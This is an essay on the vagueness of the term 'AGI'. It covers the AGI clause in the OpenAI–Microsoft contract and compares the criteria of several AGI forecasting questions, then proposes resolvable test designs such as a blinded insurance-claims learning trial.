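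A lot of money depended on the meaning of AGI in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft. A declaration of AGI would have ended some of Microsoft's rights, but according to Huxiu, the contract never made clear what AGI was. In 2023 the companies added a second trigger based on profit, reportedly about $100 billion. In February 2026 they said the definition and the process for declaring AGI hadn't changed.

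Two months later, Microsoft and OpenAI removed the trigger. Microsoft's license now runs until 2032 and its share of revenue until 2030, whether or not OpenAI declares AGI, so neither date depends on how the companies define it. They may have had many commercial reasons for the change.

The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving has defended the term "AGI" on the grounds that a vague destination was still useful from far away. Someone driving from Lisbon to Scandinavia can head northeast for days before having to choose between Oslo and Stockholm. Similarly, when machines could do very little of what people can, researchers could use "AGI" as a rough goal, and everyone else could understand from it that reaching the goal might matter enormously. The vagueness causes more trouble now that machines meet some definitions and not others.

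Dropping the term "AGI" would be difficult because laws, company charters and decades of writing use it, and most people have never heard of alternatives such as "TED-AI". A new name can also be just as vague, as "superhuman adaptable intelligence" shows. It seems sensible to keep "AGI" as the name of the general subject, but to attach probabilities and dates only to events described without the term. If a forecaster can't restate a prediction this way, it probably isn't clear enough to score.

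### What a good question needs

A good forecasting question must specify who the machine is compared with, what tasks it must do, how much relevant experience it may have, who judges the result and what settles the question. The table compares three of the questions on these points.

| | Weakly general AI | General AI | LEAP's AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference human | Typical college-educated adult | "At least some humans" | 90th-percentile professional in 2025 |
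| Tasks | Four tests | Four tests, one using a robot | 90% of useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation |
| Limit on experience | Fewer than ten SAT exams; 100 hours of play | None | None |
| Judge and rule | A demonstration or a credible statement by the developers; three people vote if there is a dispute | Metaculus staff check that the Turing test was well designed | More than half the panel must agree |

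Forecasting questions about AGI can be settled by a fixed test or by expert judgment. A fixed test is easy to score but can become irrelevant, as the Loebner prize did. Experts can take unforeseen developments into account, but then forecasters are partly predicting the experts' opinions. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) describes a 2022 tournament with 169 forecasters in which one question depended on the judgment of a single person, the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The Manifold market on weak AGI relied on agreement among "industry experts", and one commenter refused to bet because they considered such people biased. LEAP's large panel reduces the influence of any one person, but its members might take years to agree that something had happened.

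The rule also has to cover the case where nobody runs the test. Otherwise a question can stay open for years after a machine could have passed. The bet between Marcus and Brundage has a deadline, which avoids part of this problem.

For a learning-speed definition, a better question might be whether an AI system will score above the median adult in the following trial by December 31, 2028. The system and a hundred adults take the same three-week course in handling claims for an invented insurance company, whose rules the organizers have written so that nobody can have practiced them. Supervisors who don't know who did which work then grade everyone on new claims. The organizers agree to run the trial every year, and the answer is no if the system hasn't passed by the deadline.

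That would still test only one job. To test generality, the organizers could publish a list of 200 jobs, wait until the developers had submitted a system, and then draw ten at random. They would have to decide in advance how many of the ten the system needed to learn to pass.
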